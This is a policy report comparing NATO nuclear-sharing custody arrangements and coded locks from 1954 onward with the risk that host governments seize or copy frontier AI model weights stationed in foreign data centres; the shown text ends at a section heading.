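# NATO nuclear sharing and the risk of host-state seizure: what it implies for copies of frontier AI models held in several countries

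## What nuclear sharing is, and what it means to station a copy of an AI model

Under NATO nuclear sharing, the United States stores nuclear bombs in allied countries, and some of those allies equip and train their own air forces to drop them in a war. The first American warheads reached Europe in September 1954. The stock there peaked in 1971 at more than 7,000, according to *Nuclear weapons sharing, 2023* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2023), and is now a little over a hundred. The host state, meaning the country on whose territory another party keeps its weapon, has an army and controls the roads to the base and the airspace above it. What would stop its government, or mutineers, from taking the bombs?

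A company that runs an AI model in a foreign data centre faces a similar problem, because it must keep control of something valuable on another state's territory. A trained model is a large file, and running it abroad means putting that file on hardware that another government can reach. Such a stationed copy may be outside the owner's country or in one of several states that own the model jointly. In either case, it could be seized by force or legal compulsion. The comparison is this report's own, as the nuclear works cited below do not discuss stationed models.

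### Where the bombs are

The United States classifies the locations of its nuclear weapons in Europe, so every public figure is an outsider's estimate. The most detailed comes from Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025), in *El cambiante panorama nuclear en Europa*, a repost of their survey for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. They estimate that the United States keeps 100 to 120 B61-12s, guided bombs dropped by fighter aircraft, at six bases in five countries.

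| Base | Host state | Estimated bombs | Aircraft that would carry them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kleine Brogel | Belgium | 10–15 | Belgian F-16s, with F-35As due from 2027 |
| Volkel | Netherlands | 10–15 | Dutch F-35As |
| Büchel | Germany | 10–15 | German Tornados, with F-35As due from 2027 |
| Ghedi | Italy | 10–15 | Italian Tornados, with F-35As to follow |
| Aviano | Italy | 20–30 | US F-16s |
| Incirlik | Turkey | 20–30 | US aircraft, flown in for the purpose |

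The low ends of the six ranges add up to 80, so the total of 100 to 120 is not a simple sum, and the figures for individual bases are less precise than the total. About half the bombs, those at Aviano and Incirlik, are meant for American aircraft. Turkey does not let the United States base fighter-bombers at Incirlik permanently, so in a crisis US jets would have to fly in to collect the weapons, or the weapons would have to be shipped elsewhere first. Turkish F-16s keep only a contingency role.

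*Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), a continually updated page, lists 100 US bombs in Europe for the beginning of 2026 in its table and 100 to 120 in the footnote, at six or seven bases in five or six countries. The uncertainty is over whether there are bombs at RAF Lakenheath, an American-run airfield in eastern England. *Yes, US nuclear weapons have returned to RAF Lakenheath*, a Substack article by walberque, argues that the United States moved an unknown number of B61-12s to Britain between 15 and 18 July 2025, in plain view. But the Federation of American Scientists' *Incomplete Upgrades at RAF Lakenheath Raise Questions About Suspected US Nuclear Deployment* describes budget documents according to which the base still needs security and command upgrades before it can take on a nuclear mission. Satellite images in the Federation's *NATO Nuclear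 Posture Moving North* (2026), published in November, show work still under way on a fence around 22 shelters with storage vaults. The unfinished fence is stronger evidence against a large permanent stock than against a small or temporary one, so the question remains open. If bombs have arrived, Kristensen and colleagues think the European total might be around 120.

The Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative American think tank, marks a higher number, 150 US weapons, on its map of NATO Europe and notes that, given the secrecy, they could be in any member state. The range of 100 to 120 is better because it is tied to particular vaults and aircraft. But it has less independent support than the number of publications suggests, because Kristensen and Korda, who wrote *World nuclear forces* (2026), the relevant chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook, also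 worked on the other two tallies.

According to that chapter, there are five hosts, and Britain is expected to become the sixth because its government plans to buy 12 nuclear-capable F-35As and rejoin the mission. Höller (2026), in *US may consider placing nukes in Poland, Baltic States, report says*, relayed a *Financial Times* report of talks about adding more host countries, though an unnamed source told the newspaper that no agreement was imminent.

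### Four meanings of control

At each base, the bombs lie in vaults beneath the floors of aircraft shelters. An elevator raises them, and the storage system includes the consoles and software that secure and unlock them. Kleine Brogel has 11 vaults, each with room for four bombs. The US Air Force's 701st Munitions Support Squadron guards and maintains the weapons there, and would hand them to the Belgian air force if ordered to. A bilateral Atomic Stockpile Agreement with each host sets the terms for storage, custody, security and release. Under it, the two countries' armed services have a more detailed agreement. These agreements remain highly classified, though Kristensen and colleagues list some of their code names, including Pine Cone for Belgium and Toolchest for Germany.

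So who controls a bomb at Kleine Brogel? The answer depends on which of four things the question is about.

Custody means physical possession of the weapon and control of access to it. The United States has custody in peacetime, but it may keep very few people with the weapons. Under the arrangements of the late 1950s, at least one American custodian stayed with the weapons at all times, even after crews had loaded them on aircraft, while the host was responsible for their security. A lone custodian on an allied airfield can report a seizure but can hardly stop it.

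Authority is the right to order use. According to NATO's factsheet of February 2022, the alliance can carry out a nuclear mission only after the Nuclear Planning Group, the body in which allies settle nuclear policy, gives explicit political approval and the US President and UK Prime Minister authorise it. The United States has never given up its veto over the launch of its own weapons, and in the 1960s it assured the Soviet Union that it never would.

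Ability means whether the people next to the bomb could detonate it, which depends on engineering. In 1960 the US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy found that some allies could launch weapons on their own, particularly weapons already on aircraft at quick-reaction alert. Although the United States had custody of the weapons and its president had authority over their use, an allied pilot could have taken off with a working bomb. The finding led to the permissive action link (PAL), a lock that prevents a weapon from being armed until someone enters the right code.

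The United States keeps the codes, as part of what NATO calls US "custody and control". NATO's factsheet does not describe how a code would get from Washington to a crew. The Arabic-language i24NEWS article *خزائن سرية في باطن الأرض.. هل تمتلك تركيا قنابل نووية؟* says that Turkish forces who reached a bomb at Incirlik would still not have a usable weapon, because its safety mechanisms are designed to block unauthorised use.

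Consultation gives allies the right to be heard. Every NATO member except France sits in the Nuclear Planning Group. The Brussels Times reported in *NATO allies chart future of nuclear deterrence in Helsinki meeting* that the group's senior advisers met in Helsinki on 21 October 2026 to discuss modernising the alliance's nuclear capabilities. Membership gives a host influence over policy but no means of arming the weapons. A host whose own pilots fly the mission can also refuse to let them take off.

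NATO describes this arrangement as sharing the deterrence mission and the decisions that go with it, and denies that it shares the weapons. That is a fair account of custody and authority in peacetime. But once a host has stopped honouring the agreement, what matters is whether it can use the weapons, and that depends on the locks.

### What a stationed copy consists of

A modern AI model is a very long list of numbers, called model weights, that a fixed program multiplies and adds to turn an input into an output. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights until the outputs match a vast body of examples. Inference is running the finished model to get answers.

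A hypothetical model with 400 billion weights, stored at two bytes per weight, is an 800-gigabyte file that fits on a portable drive, but creating it takes a great deal of computation. By a common rule of thumb for models that use all their weights at every step, a model with *N* weights needs about 2*N* arithmetic operations to produce one token (a word or a piece of one), while training it on *D* tokens takes about 6*ND*. Training therefore takes about as much arithmetic as generating 3*D* tokens, three times the amount of text the model learned from. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, that is 45 trillion tokens of output, or 45 billion answers of a thousand tokens each.

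Whoever takes the weights avoids the cost of training, because the file already contains the result of the original data and months of computing. The new holder still needs enough chips to hold the weights in fast memory, and the electricity to run them. The 800-gigabyte model needs somewhat more than ten chips with 80 gigabytes each. Serving millions of users would take thousands of chips, but a government that wants the model for its own analysts would not need that many. A host that seizes a working data centre gets the weights, the chips and the power supply together, much as a host with nuclear-capable aircraft already owns the means of delivering a bomb.

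A holder can also change the model by fine-tuning it, which means training it briefly on a small set of additional, chosen examples. This costs a tiny fraction of what the original training did. Companies use fine-tuning to adapt a model to legal work or a particular language, but it can also weaken or remove the model's trained tendency to refuse dangerous requests. An owner therefore cannot count on the model to keep behaving well under a new holder.

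Encryption, the obvious protection, scrambles the file so that only someone with the key, a secret number, can restore it. A thief who steals an encrypted disk without the key can't use what is on it. But an ordinary chip can run the model (a process called inference) only with its unscrambled numbers, so a model in daily use has to sit decrypted in the memory of machines inside the host state. Special hardware can reduce that exposure, but how far an owner can rely on it against a government that controls the building is a hard technical question.

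The same four meanings of control apply to copies of AI models. A data-centre operator that stores an encrypted copy has custody, but without the key it has no ability to run the model, and its contract may not give it the authority to do so either. A customer who sends questions over the internet can use the model but has no custody of it. A host government might have a right to consultation, in the form of advance notice before the owner alters or withdraws the service. Assurances that a foreign copy is "under the owner's control" mean little unless the speaker says which of the four meanings applies.

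### What a host could do with a seized asset

The plainest thing to do is to use it. For a bomb, the example is the risk that the congressional committee found in 1960: an allied crew on alert had the means to take off and drop one without American consent, whether or not any crew ever meant to. For a model, it might be a host's intelligence service running the seized copy on the data centre's own chips to look for flaws in foreign software. (The AI examples here are hypothetical.)

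A host could instead hold on to the asset as leverage. In the 1990s, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave Russia the nuclear weapons they had inherited from the Soviet Union in return for security guarantees from Russia, the United States and Britain, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Weapons in Europe*. They had not seized those weapons, but the case shows that a holder can gain something from a weapon without firing it. A host with a stationed copy of a model might refuse to delete it until the owner's government eased its limits on chip exports.

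Model weights are much easier to copy than a nuclear bomb. A host that dismantled a B61 could learn about its design and recover its fissile material, but would need an industry to make a second bomb. A host with decrypted weights could send a copy of all 800 gigabytes over a ten-gigabit-per-second connection in about eleven minutes. If the owner later recovered its servers, it would still have no control over copies sent elsewhere.

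Finally, a host can stop the owner from using the asset. This could happen at Incirlik because the aircraft have to come from elsewhere. During the 2016 coup attempt, according to i24NEWS, the base lost power and the airspace closed. A host could do the same to an AI model by ordering the operator to cut the power or the network link. The owner would still have the model at home, but it would lose the computing capacity and the customers who depended on that capacity.

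Locks and encryption address only some of these risks. A good lock hinders use, and encryption hinders copying if the key is held elsewhere. Neither prevents denial, because anyone who holds the site can keep the owner out. Neither fully removes leverage, because a locked bomb in the wrong hands is still a crisis for its owner.

### Why spread copies at all

One reason an owner might place copies abroad despite these risks is speed. Light in optical fibre covers about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a user 10,000 kilometres from the data centre waits at least a tenth of a second for a signal to go out and come back. This delay matters for live speech and for software agents that make hundreds of exchanges in a row, though hardly for a long written answer.

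Resilience is a stronger reason to keep copies in several places. A fire, a severed cable or a missile can put a single site out of action, and copies elsewhere keep the service going. The Heritage Foundation sees a similar weakness in the present nuclear-sharing arrangement, because an enemy could strike or sabotage the known airbases early in a conflict.

The third reason is political. If one state holds the only copy of a model that others depend on, it can alter the model, ration it or switch it off, and the others have no way to respond. Some recent plans for a jointly owned model would therefore place copies in several member states. Nuclear sharing had a related purpose. NATO credits it with giving allies a role in nuclear decisions and helping to prevent the further spread of nuclear weapons in Europe.

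This last reason conflicts with the owner's wish for control in a way that speed and resilience do not. An owner who wants only faster service can still get it while keeping the keys and a kill switch, a means of disabling the copy remotely. But a copy meant as a check on the strongest partner has to keep working when that partner wants it off, so the host must be able to run it without the partner's consent. In 1960, Congress was alarmed to find that allied pilots had this kind of ability with nuclear weapons.

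## Dual-key weapons on allied bases, 1957 to 1962

In December 1957, NATO's heads of government agreed to stock American nuclear warheads in Europe for allied forces to use in a war. American law was supposed to keep the warheads in American hands until war began, but NATO's commanders wanted some of them ready to launch within fifteen minutes. The compromise for missiles was dual-key control, which was meant to make a weapon usable only if both the United States and the host country acted. Controls on allied bombers did even less to prevent a pilot from carrying out a nuclear strike.

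### What the law required

Section 92 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 banned the transfer or possession of atomic weapons except as the Act allowed, and the ban covered foreign governments. In 1958, Congress amended the Act so that the United States could give allies the non-nuclear parts of weapons and more of the information they needed for training. The amended Act still did not allow the transfer of a complete weapon. Congress also gave itself sixty days to veto any new military agreement for cooperation.

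Defense officials had won these changes partly by promising to keep the nuclear part of each weapon separate. *Operation of NATO Stockpile Program* (1962), a State Department observer's report, reproduces some of the testimony. In a closed hearing in January 1958, General Loper explained that the United States would hold the nuclear component until the president released it, while allies would load the rest of the weapon onto their aircraft and missiles. But he was describing older bombs, whose nuclear capsule could be removed. In the newer sealed weapons, the nuclear part was built in, so an ally whose aircraft carried one had the whole bomb.

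The stockpile agreements with individual allies did little to settle the matter. A State Department memorandum of February 1961 quotes a typical agreement, which made custody "the responsibility of the United States" and provided for American personnel in West Germany for that purpose. The agreement did not say what those personnel would do or commit the United States to releasing the weapons at any particular time. Military officers from both sides worked out the practical details, and the State Department, which had negotiated the agreements, did not receive copies of the technical arrangements until 30 January 1961.

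In 1958 the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that made the weapons, agreed that custody in practice meant the United States had to control access tightly enough that it would take "an act of force" to get at a weapon, or at information about one, without permission. The *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), by the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy), lists the rules that went with this definition. The host would protect the weapons against enemy forces and saboteurs, the United States would control the procedures for releasing them, and custody had to allow short reaction times.

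The definition requires only that a host would have to use force to take the weapons. One guard with a pistol is enough, because somebody would have to push him aside. This makes it clear when a host has broken the agreement, but the United States does not have to be able to stop the host.

### Thor and Jupiter

Thor was an intermediate-range ballistic missile that the Royal Air Force operated from sites in England. American warheads were mounted on the British-owned missiles even in peacetime. British crews ran the missiles, American custodians stayed with the warheads, and the American detachment had to take part in several of the preparations for launch. According to Ramey's *The JCAE and The Civilian Control of Atomic Energy*, the final step required two keys, one held by a US officer and one by an officer of the host country. Either government could therefore refuse a launch by telling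 its officer not to use his key.

Ramey, the executive director of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, complained that the committee had learned of the two keys only by asking. An American news magazine had published photographs of the system in February 1960, while the Defense Department still classified it as secret.

*Operation of NATO Stockpile Program* describes in more detail the keys for Jupiter, a similar missile that the United States placed in Italy and Turkey. The missiles stood upright in groups of three, with warheads attached and targets set. Crews manned the instruments around the clock so that they could launch within fifteen minutes. In the launch van, an American officer wore three keys, which opened the locks that let the crew fuel the three missiles and prepare them for firing. Another officer knew the combination to a safe containing a firing key, which he was to remove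 only on an authenticated order from SHAPE, NATO's military headquarters in Europe. Censors removed this officer's nationality from the document, but he presumably belonged to the host country's forces.

A special staff of American officers at SHAPE calculated the missiles' targets, and apparently nobody at the launch sites knew how to program different ones. Even with both keys, a faction that seized a Jupiter in a civil war could probably not have aimed it at its domestic enemies. It could still have fired the missile at the target already set, which would have been more dangerous for everyone else.

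### Armed aircraft on alert

Allied aircraft had nothing equivalent to the second key. NATO's supreme commander, General Norstad, authorised certain allies to keep two aircraft per squadron on quick-reaction alert, with bombs attached, ready to take off within fifteen minutes. The planes were not to take off until the United States released the weapons. But once ground crews had parked a loaded plane on the alert pad, its bomb needed only final arming, which the pilot did in the air.

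At a German base that the observer visited in April 1962, the German air force controlled entry to the alert area. Even the American inspectors needed permission from German superiors, which had reached the base only the day before. One American custodian stood by each plane with a pistol that he could use only to defend his own life or when the Germans asked for help. A German guard with a machine pistol stood almost beside him. The US unit had 56 people on a base with more than 1,000 Germans.

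A circle was painted around each plane, and nobody was allowed to enter it alone. This "buddy system" was meant to catch mistakes and tampering, and its designers expected two Americans to watch each other. By 1962, one of the two was a German guard, so the host country's forces were helping to supervise the American custodian who was there to keep them from getting control of the weapon.

American officials disagreed about when the United States lost custody of a bomb on an allied plane. Senator Clinton Anderson, who chaired the Joint Committee in 1960, thought it lost custody as soon as the bomb was attached, because the two countries then possessed it jointly. Congressman Chet Holifield thought the United States kept custody on the ground and lost it at takeoff. The Defense and State Departments thought it could keep custody even in flight, under careful rules for engaging an enemy.

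The test case was Genie, a nuclear air-to-air rocket that the Pentagon wanted to put on British interceptors. During maximum readiness, the British planes could have taken off with it before any shooting began. If a pilot then landed without firing, custody was supposed to "revert" to the United States, according to a committee memorandum filed with Ramey's papers. The committee objected, and the programme ran out of money in the summer of 1960. Custody that lapses in flight and resumes on landing is of little use as a safeguard, because the pilot alone decides whether to land.

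Five years later, the N.Z. Press Association's *N.A.T.O. Allies Have Nuclear Warheads* repeated a *New York Times* story about the alert aircraft. At a White House meeting in late 1961, an Atomic Energy Commission representative had asked President Kennedy, "do you realise that a Belgian pilot could start World War III?" According to the story, nobody had told Kennedy specifically how the Pentagon was arming allied aircraft.

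### The congressional inspection of late 1960

A subcommittee under Holifield visited fifteen nuclear installations in eight countries, from Britain to Turkey, at the end of 1960. Its members saw complete weapons on allied planes and missiles, with a few Americans nearby. They also found that the American commander in Paris depended on commercial telephone lines to reach warheads in Italy and some other countries. An order to withhold or withdraw a weapon might not have got through in a crisis.

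The committee's secret report reached the new Kennedy administration early in 1961. The history by the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy) quotes it at length. The committee called American custody fictional. Its main complaint was that soldiers of another country were operating a missile or aircraft with a live American weapon on it, and it doubted that the custodians' "limited possession" satisfied section 92.

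The report also accused the Defense Department of breaking its word. In 1958, officials had told Congress that nuclear components would be kept apart from the vehicles that carried them. In January 1960, Norstad decided to put complete weapons on allied planes and missiles, and the committee learned of the decision only after the procedures took effect in July. The members argued that if the administration wanted some form of joint possession, it should ask Congress to change the law.

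The committee had largely made up its mind before the tour. Six months earlier, in May 1960, it had sent the Secretary of State a letter that complained of "fictions" and objected to an American note assuring the Soviet Union that the United States kept exclusive custody of the warheads. Nobody in the Pentagon's history disputes what the inspectors saw on the bases, including who stood where and who held what, but there was disagreement over whether the arrangement counted as custody.

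In a memorandum of June 1960, Ramey also worried that the host's government might be overthrown, or that militarists in its forces might seize a missile base and start a war. The committee's report recommended, among other things, fitting every weapon in NATO Europe with a permissive action link, the kind of lock that Kennedy later decided to fit.

### The survey of April 1962

Sixteen months after Holifield's tour, the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission sent nine people to check whether the weapons were secure. Three observers went with them, two from the State Department. The party visited ten sites between 11 and 24 April 1962. One of the State Department observers wrote the surviving 30-page account, which has many names and numbers cut out.

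At the Jupiter sites, the host's troops controlled the gate and checked the credentials of anyone entering. Three of them patrolled on foot inside the fences, one for each missile, and at some sites two more patrolled outside at night with dogs. Normally, one American air policeman walked around inside to keep the warheads under what the Air Force called "surveillance". Officers repeatedly reminded the visitors that he was not a guard, and he carried a pistol for self-protection. If he noticed something wrong, he was to tell the American officer in the van. The Air Force was considering replacing him with an electronic device that would register tampering with a warhead.

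The reinforcements were also the host's troops. American briefers described a sabotage team of about five men on permanent duty, a company on call at the base, and a battalion that could arrive within four hours. These troops would have helped the Americans against a raid by saboteurs, but would have opposed them if the host tried to seize the weapons.

The Americans needed the cooperation of the host's crews to remove a warhead or to destroy it by the planned method, because those crews operated the equipment that lowered a missile to the ground. The observer called American custody of the Jupiter warheads "essentially symbolic".

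With the host's help, detaching all the warheads and getting them into the air would have taken about 45 hours, if enough cargo planes arrived from elsewhere in Europe. With more trained staff and equipment then on order for lowering the missiles faster, the Air Force expected to cut evacuation to about 24 hours and destruction to about an hour and a half. In principle, the Americans could already have destroyed the warheads in about an hour and a half by first blowing the missiles off their stands, but they had too few trained people on site. A crew could launch in fifteen minutes, so evacuation would have taken 180 times as long as a launch, and even the improved destruction time was six times as long.

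These estimates applied to one of the two Jupiter deployments. The other was almost certainly the Italian one, because it had ten launch sites and the plan for Turkey had only five. The new equipment would not shorten the evacuation there by much. Teams could carry no more than nine warheads at a time back to the airbase, so they could work at only three sites at once. Each site had three missiles, so removing all of the warheads, about 30, would take four trips over roads of up to 52 miles.

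Custody was stronger at Army sites, which shows that the weak custody at the missile and aircraft sites was a choice. The Army stored the nuclear warheads for its Honest John rockets and eight-inch howitzers apart from the launchers. American soldiers controlled the gates and had authority to shoot.

| | Jupiter launch sites | German aircraft base | Army storage sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the warheads | On the missiles | On the alert planes, with others in storage | Apart from the launchers |
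| Who controlled entry | Host's troops | German air force at the alert pads, Americans at the store | US soldiers |
| What the Americans did | Watched the warheads and held launch keys | One custodian stood by each armed plane | Guarded the warheads, by force if necessary |
| Estimated time to remove them | About 45 hours | About 4 hours | About 6 hours to be on the way out of the country |
| Estimated time to destroy them | About 1½ hours, with new equipment and staff | About 55 minutes for those in storage | About 20 to 25 minutes |

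The units estimated these times themselves, assuming that nobody would interfere. At the German base, the German air force would have had to supply all the trucks and drivers for an evacuation. The Army's arrangements also had faults, including less thorough background checks on custodians. But a host that wanted an Army warhead would have had to fight for it, and the Americans could have destroyed it without asking anyone. An officer at one Jupiter base acknowledged the same contrast within his own unit. Americans guarded the main storage area, which rarely held warheads and had nothing to launch them with, while the host guarded the live missiles.

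The observer concluded that allied forces "could easily help themselves" to the weapons already on planes and missiles, and that the United States had no effective plan to prevent it. The most likely case was a deliberate seizure in a serious crisis with the Soviet Union, when an ally disagreed with the others about what to do. The Kennedy administration wanted a pause in any European war before either side used nuclear weapons. The observer doubted that a losing commander with access to nuclear weapons would respect the pause.

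One official made this judgement after two weeks of guided visits, and the official's department had been arguing with the Pentagon over its right to inspect. The Atomic Energy Commission's members were less critical. People who had seen the sites a year earlier told the party that conditions had improved. But the members also worried about lone custodians and about the thinking behind the custodians' role, especially in the Air Force. OpEdNews' *The U S Nuclear Presence* (2020) reports that General Earle Partridge's task force had reached a compatible view in 1961, finding the safeguards for weapons under US control adequate and recommending steps to prevent the seizure of those assigned to allies.

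### The case for the arrangement

The Pentagon had a serious argument for keeping Thor and Jupiter missiles complete and ready to launch. With slower weapons, such as the Army's rockets, American custodians could hold back a vital part until the order came. Removing such a part from Thor or Jupiter would have delayed the launch too much and might have made the missile less safe, according to the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy). An unready missile was also a tempting target for a Soviet first strike. If the allies were to help deter such a strike, their forces needed to be able to launch about as quickly as American ones.

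Officials also argued for sharing on grounds of trust between allies. On 1 May 1962, a week after the survey party finished its visits, they told the Joint Committee that Kennedy would resume sending warheads for allied forces. *White House Briefing For Joint Committee On Atomic Energy* (1962) records that about 500 were in place and that the new shipments would bring the number to roughly 1,580 by July. Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defence secretary, said that the United States had sold its allies the planes and missiles and so had to supply the warheads, and that it could hardly ask Germany to hold a long stretch of the front with worse weapons than its neighbours had. McGeorge Bundy, the president's national security adviser, feared that a refusal would make Europeans doubt that America would defend them and might lead them to build their own nuclear forces.

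Both arguments explain why the United States accepted the risk without showing that it was small, and the officials at the briefing seem to have known this. When a committee aide asked whether the government would publish what it meant by custody for aircraft on alert, they replied that publishing details would be undesirable until new locks had made American custody "more effective". The president had also withheld weapons for Turkish strike aircraft for the time being.

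The legal defence tried to show that the weapons were secure. The Pentagon held that the United States had full possession of the warhead because an American officer controlled the final launch, even though both countries controlled the missile. On this view, taking a warhead would require force as well as a breach of an international agreement. In August 1961, the State and Defense Departments defended the arrangements in a joint memorandum, partly on the grounds that Americans controlled access to the weapons and were responsible for their "guardianship and safekeeping".

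*Operation of NATO Stockpile Program* contradicts that memorandum on the facts, at least for missiles and aircraft on alert. The host's troops decided who came through the gate. The custodians kept account of the weapons and had orders to rely on the host's troops to deal with intruders. The observer thought the standard for an act of force had fallen so low that a technical assault on a custodian, without a blow, would meet it. The launch keys were a real barrier, but only while an American officer remained free to refuse.

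The Defense Department had not ruled out replacing the American officer's key with a combination lock. The observer thought a lock would delay a determined user but would not prevent a launch once the officer had been removed. Such a control restrains only a host that accepts the other party's refusal. Because the keyholder is on the host's base, a host prepared to override that refusal can take the key or wire around it.

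The second key was still useful. It kept a single crew from launching by mistake, and it let either government refuse a launch as long as both honoured the agreement. The observer thought the Jupiter sites were well protected against everything except a deliberate plan by the host government or, during a revolt, by the forces at the site. Seizing the weapons would have been an unmistakably hostile act against the host's main ally. That is a strong deterrent to a government that expects to need the ally soon, but a weaker one to officers in the middle of a coup or a government that thinks the alliance has already failed it.

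To make seizure harder, the observer wanted custodians who were real guards, an American-controlled device to stop aircraft from taking off, and a way for Americans to destroy the weapons quickly without the host's help. The report also suggested using troops from a third country. German soldiers, for example, might guard another ally's Jupiters while another nation's soldiers guarded German aircraft. Ramey had already proposed an international NATO guard, alongside an American force large enough to protect the warheads, so that coup leaders in the host state would have neither the incentive nor the means to take the American key. Soldiers from a third country would have had less reason to side with the host in 1962, but they would still have needed enough strength to hold out until help arrived. Some recent plans would similarly divide the keys to a shared AI model among several states.

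## The coded locks on nuclear weapons, 1961 to today

When the congressional committee recommended coded locks for the weapons in NATO Europe, engineers already had a suitable device, which they had designed to prevent accidents. Stevens (2001) describes this history from inside Sandia, the laboratory that engineers the non-nuclear parts of American nuclear weapons, in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*.

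In the late 1950s, Sandia was adding sensors that kept a warhead from arming until it had gone through the conditions of a real flight, such as a missile's acceleration. These sensors were no use in demolition charges, which soldiers carry into place. But a Sandia engineer, Don Wilkes, had invented a switch that closed only when it received a particular series of electrical pulses from outside the weapon, and those pulses could be used in place of the flight conditions.

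In 1960, two of Wilkes's colleagues told Harold Agnew of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory about Sandia's work on such components. That December, Agnew toured the European bases as the committee's scientific adviser and came back with the idea that the switch could also solve the custody problem. An ally with a bomb on its aircraft could not arm it without the right pulses, which the United States could keep secret.

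### The orders of 1961

The Kennedy administration took up the problem within three months of taking office. *National Security Action Memorandum*, a list of presidential orders from the Kennedy and Johnson years, includes one of 6 April 1961 on securing the weapons in NATO Europe against unauthorised use. Two others from that day covered the procedures by which NATO's supreme commander would order their use and the deployment of intermediate-range missiles to Turkey. The White House was therefore dealing with the danger of seizure at the same time as the deployment of new missiles to a host country.

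Three committees studied the question over the following year, all led by military officers or Defense Department officials. Some saw no need for a lock because they thought guards and fences were enough. General Partridge's task force, however, found that "permissive links" would strengthen the controls and deserved priority, according to OpEdNews. Secretary of State Dean Rusk complained to Kennedy that the task force had not concentrated on the security of the weapons.

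Sandia originally called the device a "prescribed action link", but the armed services insisted on "permissive". Stevens connects this disagreement with the quarrel between civilian and military officials over who should control the weapons. "Permissive" suggests more room for the commander than "prescribed", which sounds like an instruction from Washington.

Kennedy and Bundy stopped sending nuclear weapons to Europe until plans for the locks were under way. Officials feared "an ally seizing a weapon" and "a psychotic attempt to fire one", as quoted by the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents.

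### Wiesner's memorandum

Kennedy asked his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, what a crash programme of locks would cost and how long it would take. Wiesner's answer, dated 29 May 1962, is attached to the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962). He began by setting out four possible purposes for a lock, each harder to achieve than the last.

The easiest goal was to stop a single deranged person from setting off a weapon. Existing precautions already helped with this, and Wiesner thought the lock would add "further and probably decisive" protection. The next goal was to meet the legal and political requirements of American control, which he left to others to judge.

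The third purpose was to keep soldiers, American or allied, from using weapons without permission in a crisis or a battle. Wiesner expected the lock to deter them, a weaker claim than he made about the deranged individual. The weaker claim is justified because a military unit has technicians, tools and perhaps days to work on the lock.

The last purpose was to prevent anyone from using a weapon that an organised group or a foreign power had seized. Wiesner said that the available equipment could not fully achieve this and would need further development, so that a weapon would destroy itself if somebody tried to bypass the lock. The first locks were therefore least able to counter the threat that most worried the inspectors at allied bases.

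Wiesner then gave Kennedy five programmes to choose from.

| Alternative | Weapons to receive locks | Total cost | Estimated completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Jupiter warheads in Italy and Turkey, and bombs for allied aircraft on quick-reaction alert | $2.9 million | June 1963 |
| II | All weapons for allied forces, except those for British aircraft and missiles based in Britain | $8.1 million | October 1963 |
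| III | All weapons for allied forces | $10.2 million | December 1963 |
| IV | As III, plus weapons for US forces committed to NATO, except those on US systems based in Britain | $15.2 million | March 1964 |
| V | As IV, plus US weapons in Britain and on aircraft carriers in European waters | $23.4 million | August 1964 |

On 6 June 1962, Kennedy chose the fifth alternative. Stevens also puts the programme's extra cost at about $23 million, of which $13.2 million was for American forces' weapons. If the only worry had been seizure by a host, Kennedy could have stopped at the third alternative. Locking everyone's weapons also guarded against American officers acting alone, and it was easier to defend to allies, who might have resented a device that only they had to accept. Kennedy ordered the Defense Secretary to consult the State Department on the political problems of scheduling the work,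 since some of the weapons were for American forces and some for allies.

The new shipments of weapons for allied forces were due by July 1962, but Wiesner estimated that locking nearly all of those weapons would take until October 1963. Many of the new weapons would therefore have spent a year or more in Europe with only the old protections. The Jupiters in Turkey still had no coded locks when the Cuban missile crisis began in October 1962.

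The White House continued to push for the locks. On 22 March 1963, the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) put the programme in the government's highest priority category. On 13 November, nine days before his death, Kennedy (1963) approved procedures for writing nuclear safety rules and asked for a summary of how the locks worked in practice.

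Installation took much longer than Wiesner had projected. Henry Kissinger told President Nixon, in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*, that all nuclear bombs in Europe were "equipped against unauthorized arming". That may have been true of bombs, and the phrase could include simple combination locks. But according to *At the Abyss*, a memoir by former Air Force secretary Thomas Reed, the Defense Secretary learned in 1974 that many American tactical weapons had no PAL. Equipping those weapons took about two more years.

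### What the lock does

A nuclear weapon needs electrical energy in the right place before it can go off, and arming makes this energy available. A PAL is essentially a switch in the arming circuit that stays open, blocking the electricity, until someone enters the right code. The code only restores the weapon to its ordinary state, in which the crew can arm it and the other safety devices still have to operate.

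The lock and the devices that prevent accidents are switches in the same circuits, but Sandia's engineers kept them separate because a single switch could not do both jobs well. According to Stevens, they wanted a safety switch to close as late as possible, after the crew had irrevocably committed the weapon to its target. They wanted the lock released soon after a valid order arrived, so that the weapon would be ready in time.

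Wiesner's crash programme used whatever equipment was nearly ready. Bombs and the warheads of longer-range missiles would get an electromechanical lock that needed a preset number. Bombs that could not take this lock would get a mechanical combination lock in the meantime. These bombs, along with artillery shells and short-range missiles, would also need a separate arming plug, kept in a safe designed to destroy its contents if anyone broke in. Wiesner had no device for the Davy Crockett, a nuclear weapon small enough for soldiers to fire from a light launcher near the front line.

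Later locks took longer codes and had more functions. Public accounts disagree on some details, including the number of digits on the mechanical locks, but the broad sequence of development is clear.

| Type | Typical weapons | Code | What it could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical combination lock | Artillery shells, demolition charges, some short-range missiles | Three to five digits | Blocked a step in preparing the weapon |
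| Category A | Missile warheads | Four digits | Opened on the ground with portable equipment |
| Category B | Bombs | Four digits | Opened from the cockpit, and later versions limited wrong tries |
| Category D | Lance missile warheads, some shells and bombs | Several codes of six digits | Opened chosen groups of weapons, and disabled a weapon after too many wrong tries |
| Category F | Later weapons | Twelve digits | Much as category D, with a longer code |

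In 1981, nearly twenty years after Kennedy's order, about half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe still had the older mechanical locks. The United States has since withdrawn the shells and short-range missiles that used them, and its only nuclear weapons left in Europe are B61 bombs.

### Who has the code

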